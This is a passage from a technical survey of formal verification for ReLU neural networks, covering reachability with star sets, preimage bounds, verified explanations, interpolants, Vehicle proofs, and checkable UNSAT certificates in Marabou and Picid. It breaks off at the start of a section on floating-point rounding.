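One can also state the radius as a single minimisation. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) minimises ε such that the changes to the pixels add up to at most ε and the output for a wrong label k is at least as large as the output for the right one. The second condition treats a tie as adversarial, which is convenient because with a strict inequality there may be no smallest ε. The experiments take k to be the second most likely label, and only the smaller digit networks were manageable. Finding the radius itself would require solving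 the problem for every wrong label and taking the smallest result.

### The set of possible outputs

The strongest true statement about the outputs alone gives the exact set of values they can take, because it entails every other such statement. A verifier can confirm that the outputs lie within a given set, but it does not find the set. Bisection can add upper bounds in any direction the user chooses, but these bounds can only enclose a convex region. The exact set may be nonconvex, like the bent path of (u₁, u₂) in the construction by Mao and colleagues.

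Exact reachability analysis computes the set of possible outputs by passing the whole input region through the network. Many tools represent regions as star sets. A star set consists of all points c + Vα, where c is a fixed point, V is a matrix and α is any vector that satisfies the linear constraints P. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) describes two operations on star sets. A layer's weights W and biases b turn c into Wc + b and V into WV, and leave P unchanged. At a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the program splits the star into two. One copy gets the constraint that the input is at least 0, while the other gets the opposite constraint and has its value for that neuron set to 0.

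In the running example, let α be the input x itself, with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The inputs to the two ReLUs are then α and −α. Splitting on the sign of α produces two stars:

- for 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, the ReLU outputs are p = α and n = 0;
- for −1 ≤ α ≤ 0, they are p = 0 and n = −α.

The last layer computes y = p − n, which equals α in both stars, so the output set is [−1, 1]. This is the strongest possible statement about y alone, but it doesn't entail y ≤ x + 1/4 because it allows x = −1 with y = 1. The stars contain more information than the output set because they keep α, and x = α and y = α together give y = x.

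The complete list of stars describes the network exactly, with one linear function for each piece of the input region. A verifier can then find the tightest bound on any linear expression by solving one linear program for each piece, without further case splits.

The number of pieces limits how well exact methods scale. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes ExactReach, an early exact method, as sound and complete but unable to scale, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with each layer. *SyReNN* (2021) gives a more optimistic account. Its algorithm considers only the activation patterns that actually occur, and it cites a theorem by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick that the expected number of pieces grows only polynomially with the number of neurons in randomly initialised networks. Training may change this growth rate, and even polynomial growth can produce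 an enormous number of pieces. A single layer with d inputs and a much larger number m of ReLUs can produce on the order of m^d pieces.

The ACAS Xu networks have many pieces, but far fewer than the limit of 2^300. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) lists counts, apparently of pieces, from 39,810 to 471,882 for eleven of these networks on one property. The paper's own method and exact star sets give the same counts on eight of the networks, as expected if the count depends only on the network and the input region. The star-set tool has no result for the other three.

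*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) extends exact analysis to networks that process images. The number of sets grows quickly with splitting, so the paper also presents a version that over-approximates the outputs and is therefore incomplete.

Two tools in the 2025 competition, nnenum and NNV, are built on star sets, but both try to avoid computing the exact output set, which makes sense because the competition requires only verdicts. According to the report by Kaulen and colleagues, NNV first tries sample inputs, then two kinds of approximation, and uses exact analysis only if these fail. Outside the competition, NNV can use exact analysis to construct the complete set of counterexample inputs for a violated property, whereas an ordinary SAT answer gives only one.

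### The inputs behind an output

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that lead to those outputs. In the running example, the preimage of y ≥ 1/2 is the interval [1/2, 1]. The two stars above give it directly, since y is at least 1/2 only in the first star, where y = α, and only when α ≥ 1/2.

Larger networks usually have too many pieces for this, so most methods compute approximations from relaxations. The triangle relaxation of the running example gives x − 1/2 ≤ y ≤ x + 1/2. The lower bound reaches 1/2 only at x = 1, so that point belongs to the preimage. The upper bound is less than 1/2 for every negative x, so no negative x belongs to it. The true preimage [1/2, 1] lies between the under-approximation {1} and the over-approximation [0, 1]. Splitting once at x = 0 makes both approximations exact.

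An under-approximation gives a sufficient condition on the input for the output property, and an over-approximation gives a necessary condition, so the two are different consequences of the network. We need an under-approximation to show that a controller brakes throughout some region, and an over-approximation to show that a vehicle outside some region cannot hit an obstacle at the next step.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) introduces INVPROP, a method for over-approximating preimages. It handles networks with up to 167,000 neurons and up to 8,112 inputs. In one test, the task was to find the states from which a double integrator, a simple model of a moving object whose controller sets its acceleration, reaches an obstacle within ten steps. INVPROP took 18 seconds and achieved an approximation ratio of 1.46 (lower is better), while an earlier method took 43 seconds and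 achieved 4,021. The true preimages were estimated from a million samples, but sampling error can hardly explain a difference this large.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes both kinds of approximation. It repeatedly splits the input region, either at an input value or at a ReLU, and describes the result as a union of polytopes (bounded regions with flat sides) that do not overlap. The goal is to reduce the difference in volume between the approximation and the true preimage, whereas a robustness verifier is designed to tighten the bound at the worst input. In one of the paper's examples, a network with two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs assigns points of a square to four parking lots, so the preimage of a lot's label is the set of points assigned to that lot. The program can stop splitting at any time and still return valid approximations.

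The polytopes don't overlap, so their volumes can be added. If an under-approximation fills at least 90% of a region, the network provably has the desired output on at least 90% of the region's volume. A single verification query can prove only that the property holds on the whole region. Repeated queries could also prove the 90% statement, by checking each box in a division of the region and adding up the volumes of those where the property holds. PREMAP splits the region in a similar way but into better-shaped pieces, and Zhang and colleagues present their algorithm for proving such proportions as sound and complete.

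Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that computing exact volumes is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a set of clauses. They train randomised decision trees to propose input regions, and guarantee with high confidence that most of each region has the desired output. This guarantee may be enough for a risk estimate, but it is not a consequence of the network's equations, because some inputs in the region may not produce the desired output.

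### Features that settle a prediction

In formal verification, an explanation of a prediction is a set of input features whose values guarantee the label, however the other features change. For example, suppose a network computes max(x₁, x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1, and the label is "high" if the result is at least 1/2. For the input (1, 1), fixing either x₁ or x₂ alone is sufficient.

A single query can check whether a set of features is sufficient, by searching for values of the remaining features that change the label. A series of such queries finds a minimal sufficient set, one from which no feature can be dropped. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) goes through the features one at a time. At each step, the verifier lets the current feature and all the features already freed vary by up to ε. If the query is UNSAT, the current feature stays free. If it is SAT, the feature stays in the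 explanation, and the solution shows how changing it can lead to a different label.

One pass is enough because each feature in the explanation has a counterexample that changes only that feature and some free features. The set of free features never shrinks, so the counterexample remains valid at the end.

Wu and colleagues prove that a sound verifier is enough to guarantee a sufficient explanation. Guaranteeing a minimal one also requires the verifier to be refutation-complete. In tests on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with ε at 5%, explanations averaged 181 pixels with a complete verifier and 331 with an incomplete one. The incomplete verifier was faster, taking 106 seconds per image instead of 175. On traffic signs the difference in size was small (357 pixels against 385), probably because ε was only 0.5% and the incomplete verifier could settle most queries without case splits.

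A minimal set is not necessarily the smallest, and the one VeriX finds depends on the order in which it tests the features. In the example with the maximum, it would free whichever input it tried first and keep the other. On the digits, testing the least influential pixels first gave the average of 181 pixels, while a random order gave 294. Each sufficient set corresponds to an implication, "if these features have these values, then the label is c", and the minimal sets correspond to the implications that no stronger one subsumes. As with clauses, there can be a huge number of minimal sets, and VeriX returns one.

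Time limits weaken the guarantee further. Elsaleh and colleagues, who search for such sets by testing groups of features, treat every timeout as SAT. The resulting set is still sufficient, but some of its features may be there only because the verifier timed out. On 70 images of traffic signs, the sets averaged almost 850 features.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) works with the same notion of minimality and uses abstraction and refinement to compute such explanations.

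Methods without proofs are much faster. Anchors, a popular one, took 13 seconds per digit, but Wu and colleagues found that only 37 of its 100 explanations for digits held through 1,000 attempts to change the label by blending in other images. They credit VeriX with 100% robustness, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because the proofs cover only changes of up to 5% per pixel, and blending in another image can change a pixel by more.

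### Interpolants

VeriX uses only the verdicts of its queries. Interpolation uses the refutation itself. Take two sets of constraints, A and B, that have no common solution. A Craig interpolant, named after the logician William Craig, is a formula I with three properties:

- A entails I.
- I and B together are unsatisfiable.
- I contains only variables that occur in both A and B.

*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) illustrates interpolation with two sets of clauses. Set A contains p and ¬p ∨ q, and set B contains ¬q ∨ r and ¬r. The only atom they share is q. Resolution derives q from A and ¬q from B, and these two resolve to the empty clause, □. The interpolant is q, the fact that A contributes to the contradiction.

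For the running example, say that an input is "positive" if y > 0, and start from the input x = 1/2. Let A be the constraint x = 1/2, and let B contain the network's equations, the input bounds and y ≤ 0. The only variable they share is x. A and B have no common solution, because the network returns 1/2 for x = 1/2. A verifier proves this by splitting on the sign of x:

- If x ≥ 0, then p = x and n = 0. The constraints x − p = 0, p − n − y = 0, n = 0 and y ≤ 0 add up to x ≤ 0. This contradicts x ≥ 1/2, which is half of the equation in A.
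- If x ≤ 0, this constraint already contradicts x ≥ 1/2.

In both cases A contributed only x ≥ 1/2, so this is an interpolant. It proves that every input from 1/2 to 1 is positive, although the query was about a single input.

The same refutation yields other interpolants. B contributed x ≤ 0 in both cases, so it excludes every x > 0. This makes x > 0 an interpolant too, and in this example it is the exact preimage of y > 0. A threshold in between, such as x > 1/4, also works. But the formula x = 1/2 satisfies the definition as well, so an interpolant may add nothing to the starting point. How much it adds depends on the refutation and on how the program extracts the interpolant from it.

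The interpolant also depends on how we divide the constraints into A and B. If A is the network and B is the negated property y ≥ x + 1/4, the interpolant relates x and y. The certificates in the proof tree for the running example give y = x, the strongest possible interpolant. Interpolation can find consequences that nobody proposed, but it isn't strongly complete, because we can't rely on it to produce any particular consequence and everything it produces must help to refute B.

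Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, use interpolants to explain predictions. Their tool starts from a sample input, as we did with x = 1/2, and returns a region in which the network gives every input the same label. The region's boundaries can express relationships between features, which a minimal set of features can't. For example, in a network that predicts the risk of heart attacks, one boundary relates a patient's age to cholesterol level.

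The networks in their tests were small:

| Data | Inputs | Hidden layers | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 13 | 50 | 0.03–0.04 s |
| Obesity | 15 | 10, 20, 10 | 0.30–0.42 s |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 200 | 9–11 s |

Each explanation from interpolation took one call to the solver. On the heart-attack network, finding a minimal set of features took 13 calls, one for each feature. Widening that result to a box, with a range of values for each feature, brought the average to about 40 calls. The interpolation regions and the boxes generally each covered some inputs that the other missed.

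The results also depended heavily on the choice of interpolant. The strongest kind freed no features on any of the three networks, so it returned only the original input. The weakest kind covered more, but for the digits it averaged more than 67,000 inequalities, too many to read as an explanation. For the heart-attack network, removing every redundant inequality reduced one kind of explanation from 51 inequalities to about 4, but increased the running time from a fraction of a second to 17 seconds. This step ran out of time on the other two networks.

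The running time of interpolation rose much less than that of VeriX as the images grew from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels. It rose more when Labbaf and colleagues added layers. They suspect the cause is their general-purpose solver, which has no optimisations for neural networks. An older method that computes preimages from interpolants has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues report that its complexity is exponential in the number of hidden neurons.

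### Verified properties as lemmas

Some consequences concern a whole system that contains the network. The language Vehicle connects verifiers to proof assistants, programs in which people write proofs that the computer checks step by step. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) divides a proof that such a system is safe into two parts. A verifier proves that the network, which controls the system, has some property ψ, and a person proves in the proof assistant that the system is safe with any controller that has ψ.

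Their example is a car that has to stay on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the wind changes by at most 1, and the sensor reports the car's position with an error of at most 0.25. The network reads the current and the previous sensor values, s and s′, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The property ψ is that

if |s| ≤ 3.25 and |s′| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2s − s′| < 1.25.

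This is an ordinary property for a verifier. Its negation gives two queries, one for each side of the absolute value. Both need only non-strict inequalities because the bound is strict.

The rest of the argument concerns the car. Let q be its current position and q′ the previous one. Its next move equals its last move, q − q′, plus the controller's change c and the change in the wind. By ψ, c is −2s + s′ plus some remainder smaller than 1.25. When we substitute this, and write each sensor value as a position plus an error, the positions cancel. The next position is then

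(previous error) − 2 · (current error) + (change in wind) + (remainder),

which is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 + 1.25 = 3 in absolute value. The next sensor value is therefore within 3.25, so ψ applies again at the following step. By induction, the car stays within 3 units of the middle of the road forever.

This result covers an unlimited number of steps, so no single verification query could prove it. Reachability is undecidable in general when the number of steps has no limit. The proof works because a person found a property ψ that is strong enough for the induction and simple enough for a verifier to check. Vehicle doesn't find ψ automatically.

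The first version of the system, described in *Vehicle* (2022), handled a controller for this car with more than 20,000 nodes. According to the paper, that was over 1,000 times larger than the networks in earlier proofs of this kind. Daggitt and colleagues have since repeated the safety proof in four proof assistants (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra). In Rocq, they also prove the safety of a device that gives patients an antibiotic, where the network chooses the doses and the drug concentration changes continuously. That proof is about 1,200 lines long.

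ψ is the only fact about the network available in the proof assistant. If a later proof step needs another fact, such as how the controller behaves when a sensor value exceeds 3.25, someone has to state it and run the verifier again. Daggitt and colleagues consider it impractical to load the network into the assistant, since earlier attempts scaled poorly and supported only three kinds of operation. They also argue that proofs about such systems rarely depend on the network's internals.

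The proof assistant does not check the verifier's work either. In Rocq and Imandra, ψ enters the proof as an axiom about an unknown function. In Isabelle/HOL, it is an explicit assumption of the theorem. The Agda version calls back to Vehicle, which looks up the stored verdict and checks that the network file has not changed since. In every case, one has to trust the Vehicle compiler and the verifier as well as the proof assistant. If the verifier wrongly reports that ψ holds, the safety theorem is still true of every controller that satisfies ψ, but it doesn't apply to the network in the car.

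## Experiments with checkable proofs of UNSAT

A SAT answer can be checked by running the network on the counterexample. An UNSAT answer is a claim about infinitely many inputs, so running the network cannot confirm it, and a bug or rounding error may have caused the verifier to miss a counterexample. A proof certificate lets a second, simpler program check the answer. In theory, every UNSAT query about a ReLU network has a certificate, because linear combination with case splits is refutation-complete. Experiments since 2022 show how often verifiers produce a correct certificate in practice, how much extra computation this takes, and what errors are found.

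The alternative is to prove the verifier itself correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues) describes this as close to infeasible because a mature verifier is a large and complex program. The developers of SMT solvers, which combine a SAT solver with reasoning about numbers and other kinds of data, had the same problem and also chose to produce certificates.

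### Marabou's certificates

When Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou in 2022, they knew of no verifier that could prove its UNSAT answers. A Marabou certificate is a proof tree like the one for the running example, with a case split at each inner node and a Farkas certificate at each leaf.

Marabou writes the constraints differently, however, which makes the leaves more compact. Current versions give every ReLU an extra variable for the difference between its output and its input, which is never negative. Let r₁ and r₂ be these differences for the two ReLUs, and let g stand for y − x. The linear part of the query is then four equations:

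1. g − y + x = 0
2. p − n − y = 0
3. p − x − r₁ = 0
4. n + x − r₂ = 0

The other constraints each bound a single variable. The negated property is g ≥ 1/4, and p, n, r₁ and r₂ are at least 0.

Suppose the verifier splits on the first ReLU. The active case adds the bounds x ≥ 0 and r₁ ≤ 0, and its leaf stores the multipliers (−1, 1, −1, 0), one for each equation. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives −g − n + r₁ = 0. The bounds make the left-hand side at most −1/4, so it can't be 0. The inactive case adds x ≤ 0 and p ≤ 0. Its multipliers (−1, 1, 0, 1) give −g + p − r₂ = 0, and the left-hand side is again at most −1/4. The sign of each variable's coefficient determines whether to use its upper or lower bound, so the leaves do not need multipliers for the bounds.

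During a search, simplex may tighten bounds many thousands of times, and many of the new bounds are not used in the final contradiction. Storing a separate proof for each would take too much memory. Marabou keeps two lists of multipliers for every variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each list shows how to derive the bound directly from the bounds in the query and the splits, even if the search reached it through a long series of intermediate bounds. If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, subtracting one list from the other gives the certificate for the leaf.

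Some bounds follow from a ReLU instead of an equation, and Marabou treats them as lemmas. For each lemma, the certificate contains a proof of the starting bound and the name of the rule used to derive the new bound. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

A program checks a certificate by going through the tree. It confirms that the root matches the query, that the branches of each split are the two phases of a ReLU in the query, that each lemma follows a permitted rule, and that the multipliers at each leaf give a contradiction. It doesn't have to choose splits or solve linear programs. The arithmetic needs no division, which makes it less sensitive to rounding.

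### Correctness, overhead and checking time

Isac and colleagues tested the certificates on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with four properties for each. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of the 180 queries. The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, and the checker rejected only 77. A single rejected leaf invalidates a certificate, so only 97 of the 113 passed. Most of the other 16 had very few rejected leaves, but one had many, perhaps because the equations in its query contain very small coefficients.

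A rejected leaf doesn't imply a wrong answer, because the multipliers may be inaccurate even when the leaf has no solution. Isac and colleagues gave the 77 leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver that avoids rounding errors. It proved each one UNSAT in less than 20 seconds, which confirmed all 113 of Marabou's answers. They suggest generally using a fast verifier for most of the search and a precise solver for the few numerically difficult parts.

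Producing certificates increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average. Checking them was faster than solving the queries "by a factor of 66.5%", which probably means that checking took about a third of the time. Isac and colleagues had not yet extended certificates to all of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, and they switched off the unsupported ones for the tests. The 5.7% therefore probably doesn't include the time lost by doing without those methods.

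### A checker with its own proof

The 2022 checker is a C++ program with no formal guarantee, and it could contain bugs or rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, a proof assistant. Imandra programs are written in a subset of OCaml, so the proofs are about the same code that runs. Imandra also calculates with exact numbers.

Desmartin and colleagues prove that if the checker accepts a certificate, the query has no solution. The argument is essentially the same as the one for the soundness of Reluplex refutations, but Imandra has checked every step. It uses only the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, which says that if a certificate exists, there is no solution. The verifier needs the harder direction, which guarantees that a certificate exists when the query has no solution, because it has to find one.

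For the tests, they used a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts collisions between two vehicles and a robot controller with 32 ReLUs. Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates, but their speeds were very different:

| Average time per query | Collisions (276 queries) | Robot (180 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou solves the query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

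The Imandra checker took more than four times as long as Marabou needed to find the answer, and roughly 8,000 and 900 times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and their use of lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to search. They expect better data structures would make the checker much faster.

The proof doesn't yet cover everything that Marabou does. The Imandra program can process lemmas about ReLU bounds, which larger queries depend on, but Desmartin and colleagues have not proved that part sound, and they switched these lemmas off in Marabou for the tests. They also left out certificates of 5 MB or more. The checker with the strongest guarantee has therefore handled only small networks so far.

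### Making certificates smaller

Certificates can also become too large to produce. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, found that the existing version of Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries with 16 GB available. They make the proofs smaller by removing unneeded lemmas.

In the active case of the running example, the second ReLU's input −x is at most 0, so a verifier may record the lemma n ≤ 0. The lemma is unnecessary because the leaf's combination −g − n + r₁ uses only the lower bound of n, which the query already contains. The program removes such lemmas by working backwards from each leaf. It keeps the lemmas whose bounds appear in the leaf's certificate, along with the lemmas that those depend on, and deletes the rest.

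The program can remove more lemmas when the contradiction holds without them. In an example from the paper, a combination totals −2 using a lemma that lowers a bound from 1 to 0. With the original bound, the total is −1, which is still a contradiction, so the lemma can be removed. The program first removes the lemmas that contribute least and stops when removing another would eliminate the contradiction. The printed pseudocode also allows a removal that brings the total to exactly 0, which is not a contradiction at a leaf. Isac and colleagues prove that removing lemmas in this order leaves the fewest possible for each list of multipliers, although the whole tree may still not be as small as possible.

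The table gives averages for both steps together. Proof size is the number of leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Proof size | Checking time | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66.4 → 7.8 s | +11% |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 → 2.6 s | +7% |
| CORA (digits) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 s | +24% |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 → 1.9 s | −2% |
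| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 s | +5% |
| SafeNLP (text) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 s | +2% |

Most of the reduction comes from working backwards from the leaves. Checking a certificate can take longer than finding the answer. On the CORA networks, which have seven layers of 250 ReLUs, checking originally took 1,633 seconds and finding the answer took 1,278.

Smaller proofs also let the verifier finish more queries. On ACAS Xu, the number of UNSAT answers rose from 82 to 104, and only 11 queries ran out of memory. The verifier did not finish more queries on MaxLeaky, where the proofs shrank least.

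Another way to get a smaller proof is to prove the property for a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes a certificate with two parts. The first proves that the simplified network never produces a bad output, and the second proves that its possible outputs include every output of the original. Together they prove the property for the original network, and each part can come from a different tool.

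The simplification removes neurons and replaces their contribution with a range. In the running example, we could remove the second ReLU and replace n with the interval [0, 1]. To justify this, we only have to prove that n stays within that interval. The output y can then range from p − 1 to p, which is enough to prove y ≤ x + 1. It isn't enough to prove y ≤ x + 1/4, because the simplified network allows y = 0 for x = −1. The original network returns −1 there, so this counterexample is spurious, and the method has to restore neurons and try again.

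The paper suggests searching without certificates and producing the two proofs only after the simplified query turns out to be UNSAT. This avoids wasting effort on proofs for simplifications that fail. According to the paper, the certificates should be smaller, but the work is still in progress and evaluation is left for later, so there are no measurements yet to compare with those for minimisation.

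### Picid and learned clauses

Certificates can speed up the search as well as document it. *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that learns from each contradiction it proves. It connects Marabou to CaDiCaL, a SAT solver, which decides whether a set of clauses without variables is satisfiable. CaDiCaL has one atom for each ReLU, true if the ReLU is active and false if it is inactive. It chooses these phases, and Marabou tests whether the linear constraints still allow a solution.

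When Marabou finds a contradiction, Picid checks which bounds the Farkas certificate uses. These bounds come from the query, from lemmas, or from the SAT solver's choices. Picid traces each lemma back to the choices it depends on, then records a clause stating that the choices involved can't all hold, so the search never tries that combination again.

A short clause is more useful than a long one because it excludes more phase patterns. Suppose the solver has chosen phases for eight ReLUs when it reaches a contradiction. A clause that lists all eight choices excludes one pattern in 256. If the certificate depends on only two of the choices, a clause with just those two excludes a quarter of all patterns. Some earlier verifiers also looked for short clauses, but they had to solve further linear programs to find them, while Picid extracts them from a proof it already has.

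In the running example, let a mean that the first ReLU is active. If the solver chooses a, Marabou finds a contradiction in −g − n + r₁ = 0. The only bound involved that depends on this choice is r₁ ≤ 0, so Picid learns the clause ¬a. The solver must then make the ReLU inactive, which leads to another contradiction. This one depends on p ≤ 0 and gives the clause a. Resolving the two clauses gives the empty clause □, so the query is UNSAT.

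Each learned clause is a consequence of the query, as Isac and colleagues point out. But like the bounds that Reluplex derives, it can depend on the negated property and be false of the network itself. The network certainly has inputs for which its first ReLU is active, even though Picid learns ¬a. What the clause says about the network is that every input satisfies ¬a or the property. In general, if Γ describes the network and its inputs, and φ is the property, then

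Γ together with ¬φ entails a clause C if and only if Γ entails φ ∨ C.

Here this means that y < x + 1/4 whenever the first ReLU is active. So even if a search times out, its learned clauses identify activation patterns for which it has already proved the property. If a certificate doesn't use the negated property, the clause is true of the network for every allowed input.

Learned clauses also remain valid when we add constraints to a query, because extra premises never remove a consequence. A verifier can therefore reuse a clause learned while testing one robust radius for any smaller radius with the same label condition. Elsaleh and colleagues used this kind of reuse to determine the robust radius for more images. The clauses don't make Picid strongly complete, however, because they contain only statements about phases, and the search learns only those that help it reach a verdict.

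### A standard proof format

Marabou's certificates have their own format, so only checkers written for Marabou can read them. Picid writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. Its proofs combine resolution with linear arithmetic, as the example shows.

In Alethe, a Farkas certificate is a clause with a multiplier for each literal. The contradiction in the active case uses equations 1 to 3 and the bounds g ≥ 1/4, n ≥ 0 and r₁ ≤ 0. These can't all be true, so the proof contains the clause that at least one of them is false. The checker uses the multipliers to verify this clause. Resolving it with the query's constraints removes every literal except the one that depends on the choice of phase, and this leads to ¬a. The SAT solver's own resolution steps complete the proof. A full certificate is a resolution refutation in which Farkas certificates provide many of the starting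 clauses.

Marabou's certificates have multipliers only for the equations, so Picid calculates the multipliers for the bounds in arbitrary-precision arithmetic. It checks that the multipliers prove a contradiction before writing the contradiction into the proof. If they don't, it writes a "hole", a step that asserts a clause without proving it. Another solver could later prove the clause or find that it is wrong.

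### How Picid performed

Isac and colleagues compared Picid with the proof-producing version of Marabou, which they adapted to write its proofs in Alethe. They ran Picid on one core and on 16 cores. In the 16-core runs, Picid divides a query into parts and combines the proofs at the end. The time limit was 90 minutes for the ACAS Xu and digit networks and 30 minutes for the others.

| Benchmark | Queries | Solved by Marabou | Solved by Picid | Solved by Picid (16 cores) |
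|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 124 | 139 | 154 |
| Cersyve | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 780 | 875 | 902 |
| Digits | 540 | 203 | 242 | 263 |

On one core, Picid was between 2.5 and 6 times as fast as Marabou on UNSAT queries. The results for SAT queries were mixed. On the digits, Picid took almost twice as long as Marabou and solved 30 SAT queries, while Marabou solved 37. This difference between UNSAT and SAT queries seems plausible, since learned clauses help exclude parts of the search, while a SAT query needs only one satisfying assignment, which a solver can find by luck.

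With 16 cores, Picid was 4.4 to 12.9 times as fast as Marabou on UNSAT queries. Using 16 cores was only 1.1 to 2.1 times as fast as using one, so most of that gain comes from the clauses. Parallel proofs took longer to check, from about 1.4 times as long on SafeNLP to about 2.6 times on the digits. Isac and colleagues suspect this is because the parallel searches don't share clauses and so prove some facts repeatedly.

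They checked the proofs with Carcara, an independent checker for Alethe that also uses arithmetic of unlimited precision. Carcara classifies a proof as valid, as "holey" if every step except the holes is correct, or as invalid. For Picid on one core, the results were:

| Benchmark | UNSAT answers | Valid | With holes | Invalid | No completed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 98 | 97 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
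| Cersyve | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | 249 | 203 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| Digits | 212 | 204 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The paper claims that more than 99.9% of the proofs were valid, but its results give a lower figure. In the one-core version, 510 of the 514 checks that finished found a valid proof (99.2%). The parallel version has the same rate, with 516 out of 520. Counting proofs with holes as successes raises the one-core rate only to 99.8%.

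The other 54 UNSAT answers have no checked proof. In some cases, preprocessing settled the query before Picid began to record a proof, and in others, Carcara ran out of time or memory. So about 90% of UNSAT answers came with a proof that passed checking.

The failures are concentrated in Cersyve, where three of the nine proofs had a problem. One of Picid's UNSAT answers there was wrong, since Marabou had found that the query was SAT. Picid's proof had holes, which showed where in the search the error could have occurred. A user who accepted only valid certificates would have rejected the answer. This is the best evidence so far that certificates catch real mistakes. In the 2022 tests, by contrast, every rejected leaf turned out to be UNSAT.

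Carcara also found invalid proofs for two Cersyve queries across the two versions of Picid. Picid's answers may still be right, but we cannot compare them with Marabou's because Marabou solved neither query.

### Other kinds of proof

A general SMT solver such as cvc5 can also write Alethe proofs, but it is too slow for this purpose. In preliminary tests by Isac and colleagues, it didn't solve any ACAS Xu queries in two hours.

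NeuralSAT, another verifier that learns clauses, also produces proofs of UNSAT, which Duong and Nguyen presented in 2025. According to Isac and colleagues, these proofs contain much less detail, and the checker has to call an optimisation solver repeatedly to fill in the rest. They therefore expect NeuralSAT to be faster than Picid, but technical problems prevented them from generating and checking its proofs to compare the two directly. Relying on a solver also means that an error in it could make the checker accept a false proof, and most such solvers use floating-point arithmetic. Checking a Farkas certificate needs only multiplication and addition.

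One can also prove a verification method sound once, instead of certifying each answer. Isac and colleagues mention a project that does this for verifiers based on relaxations, provided someone describes the method in a special language. This avoids the overhead of producing certificates but requires more assumptions about how the verifier works internally.

### What a valid certificate leaves to trust

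A valid certificate shows that one set of constraints has no solution in the real numbers. It does not cover other inputs or properties, and several steps between the user's question and those constraints remain unproved.

Marabou simplifies a query before it starts to record a proof, so a certificate can be valid even if this preprocessing wrongly removed a counterexample. Some properties also need preparation outside the verifier. For example, Picid can't handle "or", so the tests on digits split each robustness property into nine queries. Each certificate covers only one query, so the user has to trust that the nine together cover the property.

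A certificate of UNSAT doesn't prove that the constraints encode the right network and property. For example, when CAISAR replaces y > c with y ≥ c + ε, a certificate from Marabou covers only the altered query. Desmartin and colleagues plan to address this by connecting their checker to the specification language Vehicle.

A proof checker takes assumptions as given, so someone has to read them to catch encoding errors. Such errors are easy to make. An example in the Picid paper by Isac and colleagues assumes that *exactly* one of a ReLU's two phases holds. Both phases hold when the input is 0, so the assumption wrongly excludes that case. For instance, the equation ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = 0 has the single solution x = 0, but one could use this assumption to derive a contradiction that a checker would accept. The proof printed in the paper is still correct because it uses only the valid part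 of the assumption, that at least one phase holds.

Marabou's original checker is unverified and doesn't guarantee exact arithmetic. Carcara is precise but also unverified. The Imandra checker has a soundness proof that doesn't cover its treatment of ReLU lemmas, and its users still have to trust Imandra itself. Standard formats such as Alethe reduce the risk that a checker's error goes unnoticed, since several independent programs can check the same proof.

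Isac and colleagues note in their work on minimisation that verifiers assume an ideal mathematical implementation of the network. Even a flawless certificate therefore applies only to the network as computed in exact real arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds at every step.

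## Tests of verdicts against floating-point execution

Rounding can make a verdict wrong in two ways. The verifier rounds while it searches for a contradiction, so its derivation may contain errors. The deployed network also rounds while it computes its outputs, so a theorem that is correct for the network over the real numbers may be false for the program that runs. Checking a certificate in exact arithmetic catches errors of the first kind but not the second. Researchers have found wrong verdicts of both kinds. The fixes slow verification or leave some true properties unproved.

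### A sum that depends on its order

A floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits in the 32-bit format that most networks use and 53 in the 64-bit format. The 64-bit format therefore contains only even numbers between 2^53 and 2^54. If the exact result of an addition falls between two neighbouring floating-point numbers, the machine normally returns the nearer one, or the one whose last significant binary digit is 0 if both are equally near.

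Szász (2025), in slides about *No Soundness in the Real World*, adds 1, 1 and 2^53 in three orders:

- (2^53 + 1) + 1 gives 2^53
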